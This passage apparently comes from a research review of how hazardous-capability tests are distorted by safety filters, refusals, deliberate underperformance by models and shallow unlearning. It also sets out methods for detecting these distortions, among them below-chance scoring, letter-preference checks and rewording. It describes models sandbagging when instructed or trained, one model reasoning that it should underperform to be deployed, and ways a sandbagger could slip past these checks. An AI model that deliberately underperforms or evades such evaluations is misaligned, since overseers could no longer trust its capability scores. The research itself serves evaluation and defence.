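Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, counted the two separately. Their test has 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, often in an attached data file. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, running each combination three times on every task.

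The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. The team attributes this to filters that respond to alarming words, which are common in legitimate research on diseases and toxins, and miss dangers that only become clear from analysing the data. These refusal rates are therefore a poor guide even to how dangerous a task is.

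Most of the refusals came from filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%. The model received only the 60% of tasks that the filter let through, so its refusal rate on the tasks it received was about 7%. These runs don't show how many of the blocked tasks it would also have refused.

When a filter blocks a request before the model can answer, the refusal isn't evidence about what the model knows, because the filter would block the same request whatever the model had learned. Filters that screen replies are a partial exception. A block may mean that the model had started to write something hazardous, which would be weak evidence that it has the knowledge.

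According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, after its own assessments found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The filter is a set of smaller AI systems that send flagged requests to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter to allow more harmless questions, which cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. A public biology test run before and after that change could give very different scores even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

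A commercial model's refusal rate can change within months, so it should be reported with the date of the test. When outside testers Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of their high-risk biology requests, up from 45.5% in May. A filter produced none of its refusals in May but almost all of them in July. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, attributes the rise to the new filter in its summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same.

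Weidener and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the difference between commercial models comes from their providers' systems. They gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. When they varied the system prompt on a smaller set of prompts, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by between 27 and 87 points. One would expect this if a filter mostly determined whether the Anthropic models refused, while the other models' refusals came mostly from the models themselves. However, a model with very consistent refusal training could produce the same pattern as a filter.

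### Filters on multiple-choice tests

The finding that forced-letter tests avoid refusals applies only to refusals by the model itself. A filter can still block a question because of its subject, whatever form the answer takes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports how this affected Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures.

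Neither figure measures Fable 5 alone, because the lower one counts the filter's blocks as errors and the higher one includes another model's answers. Substituting another model can also make a hazard score too low, and it can be harder to notice than a refusal because the tester receives a normal-looking answer. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer itself. Some agentic tasks changed models partway through.

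Agentic tests are especially likely to be blocked because the model reads so much material during the task. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to its help pages. A document that the model opens halfway through a harmless task can therefore trigger a block.

Wintermute and colleagues could identify blocked questions because each provider's filter left a recognisable message or code in the run's log. Marshall and colleagues and the *Beam Model Technical Report* both count empty replies as refusals, although a technical fault could also produce one. Even a perfect log cannot show how the model would have answered a blocked question. That requires a test with the filter switched off, which usually only the developer can run, often on a helpful-only model (a version trained without refusals).

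## Deliberately wrong answers and what a below-chance score shows

A tester with good logs can count refusals and filter blocks, but has to look for a pattern across many questions to spot deliberately wrong answers. The most telling pattern is a score reliably below chance. A model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that it recognised the right answers and avoided them. Such a score is strong evidence, but many models that underperform on purpose never score that low.

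### Underperforming on instruction

A widely cited study, *AI Sandbagging* by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), found that models could do worse on WMDP while keeping their scores on general tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describes one of the study's experiments, in which the model was instructed to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model made more mistakes than it did under a control prompt. In other experiments, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and got models to aim for scores chosen in advance. The study first appeared in June 2024, so its models are now at least two and a half years old.

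The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the target-score experiment on newer models, using 200 questions from MMLU, which tests general knowledge rather than hazards. Each prompt gave the model one of eight target scores between 0% and 100%. When the target was below the model's normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed it by an average of 11 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each missed by 13. QwQ-32B missed by 56 because it mostly kept answering as usual.

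The same report concludes that models which follow instructions well are easier to push into underperforming, but its own results are more mixed. Qwen3-8B scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the report's instruction-following test (87.2% against 81.9%), yet missed the low targets by 48 points.

In the most recent study, *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave current commercial models 250 four-option questions on general knowledge and science and asked them to perform at a given percentage of their normal ability.

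| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | no result |

Neither model could match a target score. Both answered almost normally when asked for 60% or more, and got nearly everything wrong when asked for less. A likely reason is that a model given each question in a separate conversation can't keep a tally of its score. To score 60%, it would have to miss each question with a probability of about 40%, but it seems to either answer all of them normally or try to get them all wrong. Some models in the 2025 report, such as DeepSeek-V3, came closer to their targets, but the prompts and questions were different, so this doesn't show that newer models are worse at matching a target.

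Gan and colleagues got a more believable low score from GPT-5.6 by telling it to answer as a beginner student. Its score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters. A tester who saw only those answers would have little reason to suspect that the model knew more. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B's score fell only from 90.2% to 83.5% with a similar prompt.

### Ability and inclination

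Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to the conclusions researchers draw from such experiments. They compare research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. In the WMDP study, the models that underperformed had been instructed or trained to do so. The results therefore fit the mundane explanation that models tend to do what users tell them.

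These studies show that models can choose wrong answers convincingly when instructed to, but not that they tend to do so otherwise. Summerfield and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. The ability alone matters when reading a hazard score, because it means a tester can't rule out sandbagging as an explanation for a low score. These experiments don't show how likely that explanation is.

Summerfield and colleagues add that obedience would be much less concerning to governments and developers. That is fair if the worry is that a model has its own plans. It is less reassuring when an outside body tests a developer's model, because a developer who wanted a low score could instruct the model to answer wrongly.

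Some researchers have tried to test whether models are inclined to underperform. Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and let it learn that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the model did worse when it had this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The prompt did not ask for wrong answers, so this experiment tests inclination more directly than the WMDP study. But the prompt supplied both the goal and the reason for failing the test, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that without a clear theory one can't say whether a model in this kind of scenario is scheming or following the implied instructions.

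*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more careful design, in which researchers give a model a harmless test but claim that it stands in for a dangerous-capability evaluation. They also train the model on invented documents that support the claim, then check whether the claim lowers its score. They use only questions that the same model answered correctly without the claim, and they leave out runs with no answer, so neither ignorance nor refusal should explain a large drop. A small drop could still be noise, because a model that gets a question right once may miss it the second time.

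The models in that experiment also had a system prompt with instructions to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests. The experiment is therefore useful for checking whether the method catches a known sandbagger, but it is not evidence that a model without such a prompt would behave the same way.

### Forced-choice tests in clinical psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem with malingering, which is faking an illness or disability. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins more than 10 times, each time asking which set was worth more, and he always picked the wrong one. Someone who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, and the probability of 10 wrong guesses in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. To be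 wrong so consistently, he had to know which set was worth more.

Symptom validity tests are a standard procedure based on this reasoning. The examiner asks many questions with two possible answers and tells the person to guess when unsure. Someone with real memory loss should score near 50%, and a score well below that indicates that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

These tests rarely misclassify honest people (high specificity) but miss many who are faking (low sensitivity). *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) cites laboratory studies in which the tests detected 40% to 60% of fakers and correctly cleared about 95% of honest performers. About 40% of the fakers chose wrong answers, and the tests detect this strategy well. Another 45% to 50% suspected that too many wrong answers would give them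 away, so they mixed right and wrong answers and scored near chance.

Sensitivity is probably lower still outside the laboratory. MDedge's *Neurocognitive impairment: feigned, exaggerated, or real*, a review for clinicians, reports that 25% to 40% of compensation-seeking patients fail a validity test, but very few of those who fail score significantly below chance. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people, most of whom reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. The Test of Memory Malingering (Tombaugh, 1996) produced below-chance scores less often than the other two, and using several tests identified more below-chance scorers than using one.

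Clinicians avoid the low sensitivity of a below-chance cut-off by setting the pass mark well above chance. The Test of Memory Malingering is so easy that patients with real memory problems usually pass it, so even a mediocre score is suspicious. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, the test's usual cut-off flagged 80% of volunteers who were faking and none of the others. A hazard test has no equivalent pass mark because nobody knows in advance what an honest model should score, so chance is the only fixed reference point.

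Clinicians need more than a very low score to diagnose malingering. Slick, Sherman and Iverson (1999), in *Diagnostic criteria for malingered neurocognitive dysfunction*, proposed criteria for possible, probable and definite malingering. According to *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, these criteria require that the person have a substantial external incentive and that psychiatric, neurological or developmental factors not fully explain the behaviour.

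*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that language models learn from text that includes psychological tests and descriptions of how people answer them. A model might therefore answer as a malingerer would because those answers fit the situation in the prompt. It would still need to know the right answers to avoid them, but its score would not be evidence of a motive.

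### When a four-option score is below chance

The scoring formula introduced earlier gives the point at which avoidance pushes a score below chance. If a model gives a readable answer to every question, r and u are zero, and the formula becomes:

A = k(1 − d) + (1 − k)g

As before, k is the share of answers the model knows, d is the share of those it misses on purpose, and g is its success rate on the questions it doesn't know. The score A is below g only when k(1 − d) is less than kg, so d must be greater than 1 − g. With blind guessing among four options, g is 25%, so the model must deliberately miss more than 75% of the questions it knows. This threshold is the same whether the model knows a tenth of the answers or nearly all of them.

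That explains why the method misses so many sandbaggers. A model that knows 90% of the answers and deliberately misses half of those scores 47.5%, which is still almost twice the chance level.

A score slightly below 25% could also be bad luck. For n questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), and a guesser has about a 1% chance of scoring more than 2.33 standard errors below 25%. The table shows these cut-offs for the three parts of WMDP. The last two columns show how many questions a model must get wrong despite knowing the answer to score below them.

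| Part of WMDP | Questions | 1% cut-off | Must miss, if it knows 60% | Must miss, if it knows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 22.2% | 80% | 89% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 20.0% | 83% | 100% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 22.7% | 79% | 86% |

On the chemistry questions, a model that knew 20% of the answers would have to deliberately get all of those questions wrong just to reach the cut-off. The test is therefore least likely to catch models with little knowledge to hide, which is a tolerable weakness. A tester who checks many models or subjects needs a stricter cut-off, since about one in 100 models that only guess will score below this one by chance.

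For the 250 questions that Gan and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 18.6%. Random guessing could therefore produce Claude Opus 5's score of 22.4%, although the model's normal score makes that explanation implausible. The model also scored 1.2%, or three right answers out of 250, and random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a trillion trillion tests.

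A very low score also gives an estimate of how much the model knows. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest correctly at rate g. Even if it avoids every answer it knows, it will get some of the others right by accident, so its score A can't be lower than (1 − k)g, which means k ≥ 1 − A/g. Claude Opus 5's score of 1.2% when it failed deliberately puts k at 95% or more, close to the figure of about 96% implied by its normal score of 96.8%.

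### Small models that don't avoid the right answer

In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli tested whether the clinical method works on language models. The study was a preregistered pilot, meaning that Cacioli published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) and 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in all.

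One of Cacioli's instructions was to underperform deliberately, as if the model were much weaker. Cacioli had decided in advance that the method would be worth pursuing if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% chance level. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law.

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama responded to it, missing 35% to 70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. But with ten options, that share, d, has to exceed 90% before a score drops below chance, so Llama was far from the threshold even in the subject where it missed 70%.

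A different instruction worked much better on two of the models. The table gives their scores on the economics questions.

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi avoided right answers very well when the prompt explicitly told them to. Cacioli suggests that models don't take an instruction to underperform as an instruction to find the right answer and avoid it. Underperforming is a vaguer goal, and a model can meet it in many ways without scoring below chance. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below chance when the prompt asked for a low enough score, so Cacioli's negative result probably doesn't extend to the largest current models.

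The economics result also shows that the estimate of k can be too high. Qwen's score of 2.4% would imply that it knew at least 76% of the answers, but its normal score implies only about 50%. The estimate assumes that a model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer, but a model looking for the least likely option only has to recognise one that is clearly wrong, which is easier than finding the right one among ten. A below-chance score can therefore come from partial knowledge, and a tester should not convert it directly into a hazard score.

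### Favourite letters

Llama did worse mainly because it shifted its answers towards the middle of the ten option letters. When told to underperform, it chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, whereas its normal answers were spread almost evenly over the letters. Its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E and fell by 22.7 points on those whose right answer was A. A model that was avoiding right answers would have done worse on both sets of questions.

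The pilot did not show whether Llama's choices depended on the letters or on the text of the answers. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by asking the same 2,000 questions again with the options rotated by one to nine places. Llama should choose the same letter after the rotation if its choice depended on the letter, but a different letter, following the text, if it depended on the text.

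The result for individual questions was ambiguous. After the move, Llama chose the same letter on 37.3% of questions, the same text on 19.7%, and neither on 43.0%. Cacioli's main preregistered test required the same letter on at least 50% of questions, so it failed. The overall distribution of letters was much clearer. E received 51.2% of the answers before the move and 49.9% after it, and the shares of F and G also barely changed. Llama normally got 38.0% of questions right, but it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

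These results come only from Llama, because Qwen and Phi again mostly ignored the instruction. The letter preferences also changed between the pilot and the follow-up, although the models and questions were the same. Llama's share of E answers rose from 31.8% to 51.2%, and Phi's preference for J disappeared. The results support the conclusion that a model can underperform by favoring certain letters, but not that E and F are reliable signs of it.

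Training can have the same effect. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker model, then strengthened or weakened the effect of that training to reach chosen scores. On held-out questions, the model's scores came within about 2 points of the targets. But the lower the score, the more often the model answered D. At 50% accuracy, D made up 74% of its answers, and in the most extreme setting, 97% of the new errors were Ds. Two Llama models answered A most often instead. None of the ordinary models tested for comparison chose the same letter for more than 30% of its answers.

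To test how much of the drop came from the letter preference, the team used half of the questions to measure how far the training had raised the model's internal score for D. They then subtracted that amount on the other half, and accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%. The preference for D therefore caused more than half of the apparent loss of ability, and the model still had most of the knowledge. When the model had to write structured commands for software tools instead of letters, it could not use this shortcut, and its errors looked much like those of a weaker model.

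For hazard scores, the most worrying feature of this result is that a model that always answers D gets about a quarter of the questions right, which many unlearning papers treat as the sign of successful removal. Publishing the number of times a model chose each letter would take almost no effort and would show whether a score of 25% came from varied guesses or from one letter.

An uneven distribution of answer letters does not prove sandbagging, because models that don't know the answers can also favour one letter. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, found that Claire-7B mostly picked D, CroissantLLM Chat mostly C and Luciole-1B mostly B, with no instruction to underperform. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt removed most of this bias from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, but not from the models that scored at chance. A letter preference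 is therefore suspicious mainly when it is new, for example when it appears only under a certain prompt or after a round of training.

### Errors on easy questions

A weak model loses most of its marks on hard questions, whereas a model that chooses wrong answers on purpose may also lose marks on easy ones. Orthey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people faking a cognitive deficit scored below chance on easy items and closer to chance as the items became harder.

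Gan and colleagues found a milder version of this in the model they trained to do worse. They set it to score 75%, close to the 73% of a naturally weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B. On the easiest third of the questions, the weaker model scored 83% and the trained model 78%. On the hardest third, the weaker model scored only 15%, whereas the trained model scored 41%. The comparison is a little rough because the weaker model answered about twice as many questions, but the gap on hard questions is large.

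Testers can run the same check on WMDP, ranking its questions by how many other models get them right. Unlike the below-chance test, this check can raise suspicion about scores far above chance. However, a model could evade it by copying the profile of a weaker model, and unlearning that damages a model's knowledge unevenly could produce an odd profile without any deliberate errors.

### Innocent causes of a below-chance score

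A model can score below chance without avoiding correct answers if the scorer counts unreadable replies as wrong, so this is the first explanation to rule out. Such replies lowered the score of the RMU model discussed earlier to 14.3%. If the readable replies alone score at or above chance, as they did for that model, there is no sign of avoidance. Refusals have little effect on this check, because a model that refused every question it knew would still get about a quarter of the others right if it guessed. In his pilot, Cacioli excluded refusals from the main analysis, then repeated it with refusals counted as wrong and got the same result.

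A letter preference can lower a score only slightly if the answer key is well balanced. Gan and colleagues show that a model choosing letters independently of the right answers will score, on average, between the shares of the rarest and most common letters in the key. In their test, the rarest letter was D, with 23.7% of the right answers. A tester can find the rarest letter's share from the key and use it instead of 25% to calculate a cut-off.

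Moving the options around removes the effect of a fixed preference for one letter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by running MMLU with every right answer at A, then with every right answer at B, and so on. A model that always answers D would score 0% in three runs and 100% in the fourth, averaging exactly 25%, so such a preference can't explain an average well below 25%.

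Misleading wrong options are harder to rule out. Suppose a cookery test asks why cooks sear meat, and one option is that searing seals in the juices. This is a popular myth, so a model that has read many recipes may choose it more often than a model that guesses at random. Honest but misinformed models would score below chance on a test made up mostly of such questions. One check is to give the same questions to other models of similar ability and see whether they choose the same wrong options. Another is to drop the questions that every model gets wrong under normal instructions and recalculate the score, which Cacioli also planned in advance.

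A model can score below chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. The longest option is right 46% of the time, so the other three share the remaining 54%, or 18% each. A model that knew no biology and never picked the longest option would therefore score about 18%, well below the 22.2% cut-off. Gan and colleagues treat a score below the minimum set by the answer key as proof that a model is using its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, provided that certain assumptions about the key hold. Their conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, because a tendency to avoid long answers could also produce a low score. Shuffling the options wouldn't reveal this tendency, since the longest option would still be the longest. The tester has to count how often the model picks the longest option, and check whether it still scores below chance on questions whose options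 are of similar length.

A wrong answer key can also push a score below chance. Scattered mistakes are unlikely to do this, because more than three-quarters of the key would have to be wrong to bring a perfect model below 25%. A systematic mistake can do it easily. If a program numbers the options from 0 and the key numbers them from 1, every right answer shifts by one place and an excellent model scores close to zero. Testing a second model known to be good at the subject will reveal the mistake, because it will score close to zero too.

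Graders can also mark right answers as wrong. Gan and colleagues had two people read 740 transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The readers found that 16.5% of those from the model with the lowered score were actually correct, as were 17.5% of those from the naturally weaker model. Errors that affect both models equally don't distort the comparison between them, but they make both scores too low. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong is the simplest way to estimate the size of this effect.

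## Asking the same question in other words

A model that sandbags carefully can score at or above chance and spread its errors evenly, so its answers to a single test may show nothing unusual. A tester can then ask the same questions in a different wording, language or setting, such as a casual chat instead of an exam. A model that lacks the knowledge should do badly on every version. A large gap between equivalent versions therefore suggests that the model has the knowledge and that something about one version suppresses it.

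The gap alone doesn't identify the cause. Refusal training, an instruction to underperform and shallow unlearning can all depend on wording.

### Rewording can change the difficulty

Wording affects scores even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had the same knowledge available. They gave each model a school science test in its own language. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts, as in the cloze format, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the models wrote their own answers, the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish one 33.2%. The five-point gap therefore probably came from the wording of the answers rather than a difference in knowledge.

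Rewording only the correct answers, using whichever paraphrase the model rated most probable, raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Even a model that knew nothing would show part of that gain, because an answer with several wordings has more chances to get a high probability than an answer with only one. To avoid this, Janeiro and colleagues recommend trying up to six wordings of every option, right or wrong, and keeping the most probable wording of each. This method shrank the gaps between models with the same knowledge to less than one point.

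A tester who rewords a hazard test therefore needs a cooperative baseline, meaning the scores of a similar model that isn't hiding anything, on both versions of the questions. The useful quantity is the difference between two differences:

G = (S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the suspect model's scores on the original and reworded questions, and C₁ and C₂ are the cooperative model's. Suppose the suspect model scores 30% on the original questions and 62% on the reworded ones, while the cooperative model scores 70% and 66%. The rewording made the questions slightly harder for the cooperative model, so G is (62 − 30) − (66 − 70), or 36 points. If the cooperative model had gone from 40% to 70% instead, G would be only 2 points, and the suspect model's rise would mostly show that the new questions were easier.

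The original model is an obvious baseline for an unlearned model. A developer can also use a helpful-only version. An outside tester who suspects a new commercial model of sandbagging may have neither, and must then compare it with other models of roughly similar ability.

The new wording must also keep the meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase 53,966 ordinary benchmark questions, then checked the results for changes in meaning. The model refused only 31 of them, typically because explicit language or other content triggered its safety training. Refusals would probably be more common with a hazard test, and the reworded version could then lack the most sensitive questions.

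### Formal and casual questions

One experiment used this idea to look for sandbagging on WMDP's biology questions. A program wrote a formal version of each question, which looked like part of an evaluation, and a casual version with the loose spelling and punctuation of a chat message. Both versions were open-ended, because early trials suggested that models treated any question with answer options as a test, even if it was casually worded.

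Three commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each went through five trials of 200 questions:

| Trial | Questions | Instruction to underperform on tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal | No |
| 2 | Casual | No |
| 3 | Formal | Yes |
| 4 | Casual | Yes |
| 5 | Casual, with a label saying that this is an evaluation | Yes |

The first two trials are the cooperative baseline, and the gap between them was small. With the instruction, all three models did worse on the formal questions than on the casual ones, with accuracy gaps above 50%. GPT-5.2 did as well on the casual questions with the instruction as without it. Adding the label in the fifth trial also cut accuracy by at least 50%, so the models mostly hadn't recognised the unlabelled casual questions as a test.

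With 200 questions per trial and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two trials is about 5 percentage points if the trials are independent. Chance could therefore explain a gap of up to about 10 points, but not one of 50.

However, the experiment made sandbagging about as easy to detect as it could be. The system prompt told the models to answer wrongly if a question looked like a laboratory's test and correctly if it looked like a real user's, and the two versions differed in exactly that way. Comparing them can therefore catch a model that follows such an instruction, but a model that had learned to sandbag in training might react to different cues.

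The accuracy figures also exclude refusals, so the formal and casual scores may cover slightly different questions. This is unlikely to explain much of a 50% gap, but it could matter for a small one.

### Rewording questions for unlearned models

Researchers have used rewording more often on unlearned models, where the original model serves as a baseline. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, on two small models. They translated the questions, turned them into poems and conversations, replaced technical terms, and added solved examples from unrelated subjects before them. Some scores rose more than tenfold. They concluded that unlearning probably leaves the information in place and teaches the model a filter that stops it from answering hazardous questions.

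A simpler explanation for many of these increases is that rewording got the model to produce a letter more often, since Doshi and Stickland counted unanswered questions as wrong. For Zephyr-7B after RMU, translation doubled the score on WMDP's biology questions from 14.6% to 29.3%. But accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39.1% to 32.1%, which implies that the share it answered rose from about 37% to 91%. If unanswered questions are instead given the 25% expected from guessing, the score rises only from about 30% to 32%.

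The largest reported increase, 1,750%, has the same problem. It was for a Llama model unlearned with LLMU. The model's cybersecurity score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance. Doshi and Stickland made such results more likely because, in most cases, they picked a version of the unlearned model that scored below 20%. Few models that answer every question score that low, so this rule tended to select models that often failed to answer.

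It is harder to dismiss their finding that, after LLMU, the same Llama model's biology score rose from 3.0% to 37.4% when the questions were in another language. That is well above what blind guessing would give, even with every unanswered question counted as wrong. But always picking the longest option would score 46%, so clues in the options could account for the result.

Jang and colleagues tested the filter hypothesis more thoroughly. They applied similar rewordings to WMDP's biology questions and tested models treated with eight unlearning methods. They recorded the models' written answers and the probability of each answer letter, which a filter that affected only the written answers would leave unchanged.

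The table shows scores based on answer-letter probabilities for two versions of Zephyr-7B, which scored 66.5% before unlearning. The last three rows are for the original questions preceded by irrelevant text, which is in a different language in each row.

| Version of the questions | After RMU | After ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| Rewritten as a conversation | 30.4% | 29.8% |
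| Rewritten as a poem | 32.2% | 28.7% |
| Technical terms removed | 30.7% | 31.1% |
| Translated into German | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Irrelevant text, first language | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Irrelevant text, second language | 34.2% | 37.8% |
| Irrelevant text, third language | 30.1% | 55.1% |

The RMU model's scores stayed between 26% and 34% across all the versions, including about a dozen translations. That is not much more variation than chance would produce. Its written answers varied more, with the share of readable replies ranging from 23% to 52% and the score, counting unreadable replies as wrong, ranging from 9% to 19%. Rewording therefore changed how often the model produced a letter, but didn't uncover hidden knowledge of which letter was right.

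The ELM model's score, by contrast, rose sharply with the most effective irrelevant text. It gained 25 points when measured by letter probabilities, and reached 57.3% when the model wrote its answers. Formatting can't explain the gain, because about 90% of the model's replies were already readable without the added text. The text can't have made the questions easier either, since it contained no biology and left the questions unchanged. Three other models treated with ELM improved by 18 to 25 points with the same text. The most plausible explanation is that ELM had suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it, and that the irrelevant text disrupted the suppression.

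Jang and colleagues also found evidence for this inside the models, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations. In the ELM model, the probes did much better when the irrelevant text came first, so the text restored the information inside the model as well as in its answers. In the RMU model, the probes found nothing useful with or without the text.

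The simplest filter hypothesis fits neither RMU nor ELM well, because both methods also lower the score calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters. An ordinary hazard test would not show the difference between them, because models treated with either method score about 30%.

Rewording the questions also had little effect on scores for the other six methods. Jang and colleagues found that models treated with four of these methods had lost general ability, which makes their stable scores less impressive.

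### Other languages and scripts

A true control for unlearning is a model that has never seen the material. Making one for hazardous biology would usually require training a new model from scratch, but making one for invented facts takes little compute. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models facts, mostly about fictional people, in one language, then made them unlearn some of these facts in the same language. For each model, they also trained a control on everything except the facts to be forgotten.

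They measured the probability that each model gave to the right answer and calculated how much of the original learning was left:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_F − p_O)

Here p_F is the probability before unlearning, p_U the probability after it, and p_O the probability in the control. R is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the control, and 1 if it has forgotten nothing. The amount removed is 1 − R. Subtracting p_O accounts for the probability that a model gives the right answer even if it never learned the fact.

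The tests covered 174 combinations of language and script. The table gives averages for three unlearning methods. SimNPO and GradDiff both train a model to make the unwanted answers less likely.

| | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the language used for unlearning | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removed when question and answer are in another language | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
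| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

In most languages other than the original, RMU and SimNPO left a measurable part of the knowledge in place. A tester who checked only the original language would have concluded that all three methods worked almost perfectly. GradDiff's 110.5% means that it made the right answers less probable than they are in a model that never learned them. Like a score far below chance, this is a sign of active suppression or damage.

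The percentages exaggerate how much knowledge was left after RMU. Teaching a fact in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on average in that language, but by only 0.09 when both the question and the answer were in another, so the large share that RMU left was a share of this smaller gain.

Changing only the script gives a cleaner example, because the language stays the same. Skow and colleagues had a model unlearn a fact about an invented author using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the model had learned not to respond to the question in one script.

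These results seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, who found that translation had little effect on RMU's score on WMDP. This may be partly because Jang and colleagues appear to have translated only the questions. When Skow and colleagues changed only the language of the question, RMU's removal rate was 91.1%, much closer to complete. The material also differs, and an invented fact learned recently from a few examples may be stored differently from a field of biology learned from thousands of documents. The figures for fictional people are therefore not a good estimate of what RMU leaves behind on hazardous topics.

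### One alarming word in a harmless question

A tester can reword a hazardous question to see whether a model's score recovers or, in reverse, add a hazardous word to a harmless question to see whether the score falls.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this with the general exam MMLU in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks. In each question, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the text used for unlearning. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right. The correct answer was unchanged, so the replacement should have made no difference or made the questions easier. It generally made them easier for the original Zephyr-7B.

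After RMU, the same change lowered the model's score by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 points on college biology, to close to chance. The model had answered many of these questions correctly before the replacement, so the added word caused the drop, not a lack of knowledge. Such words appear throughout WMDP and could cause a low score there too.

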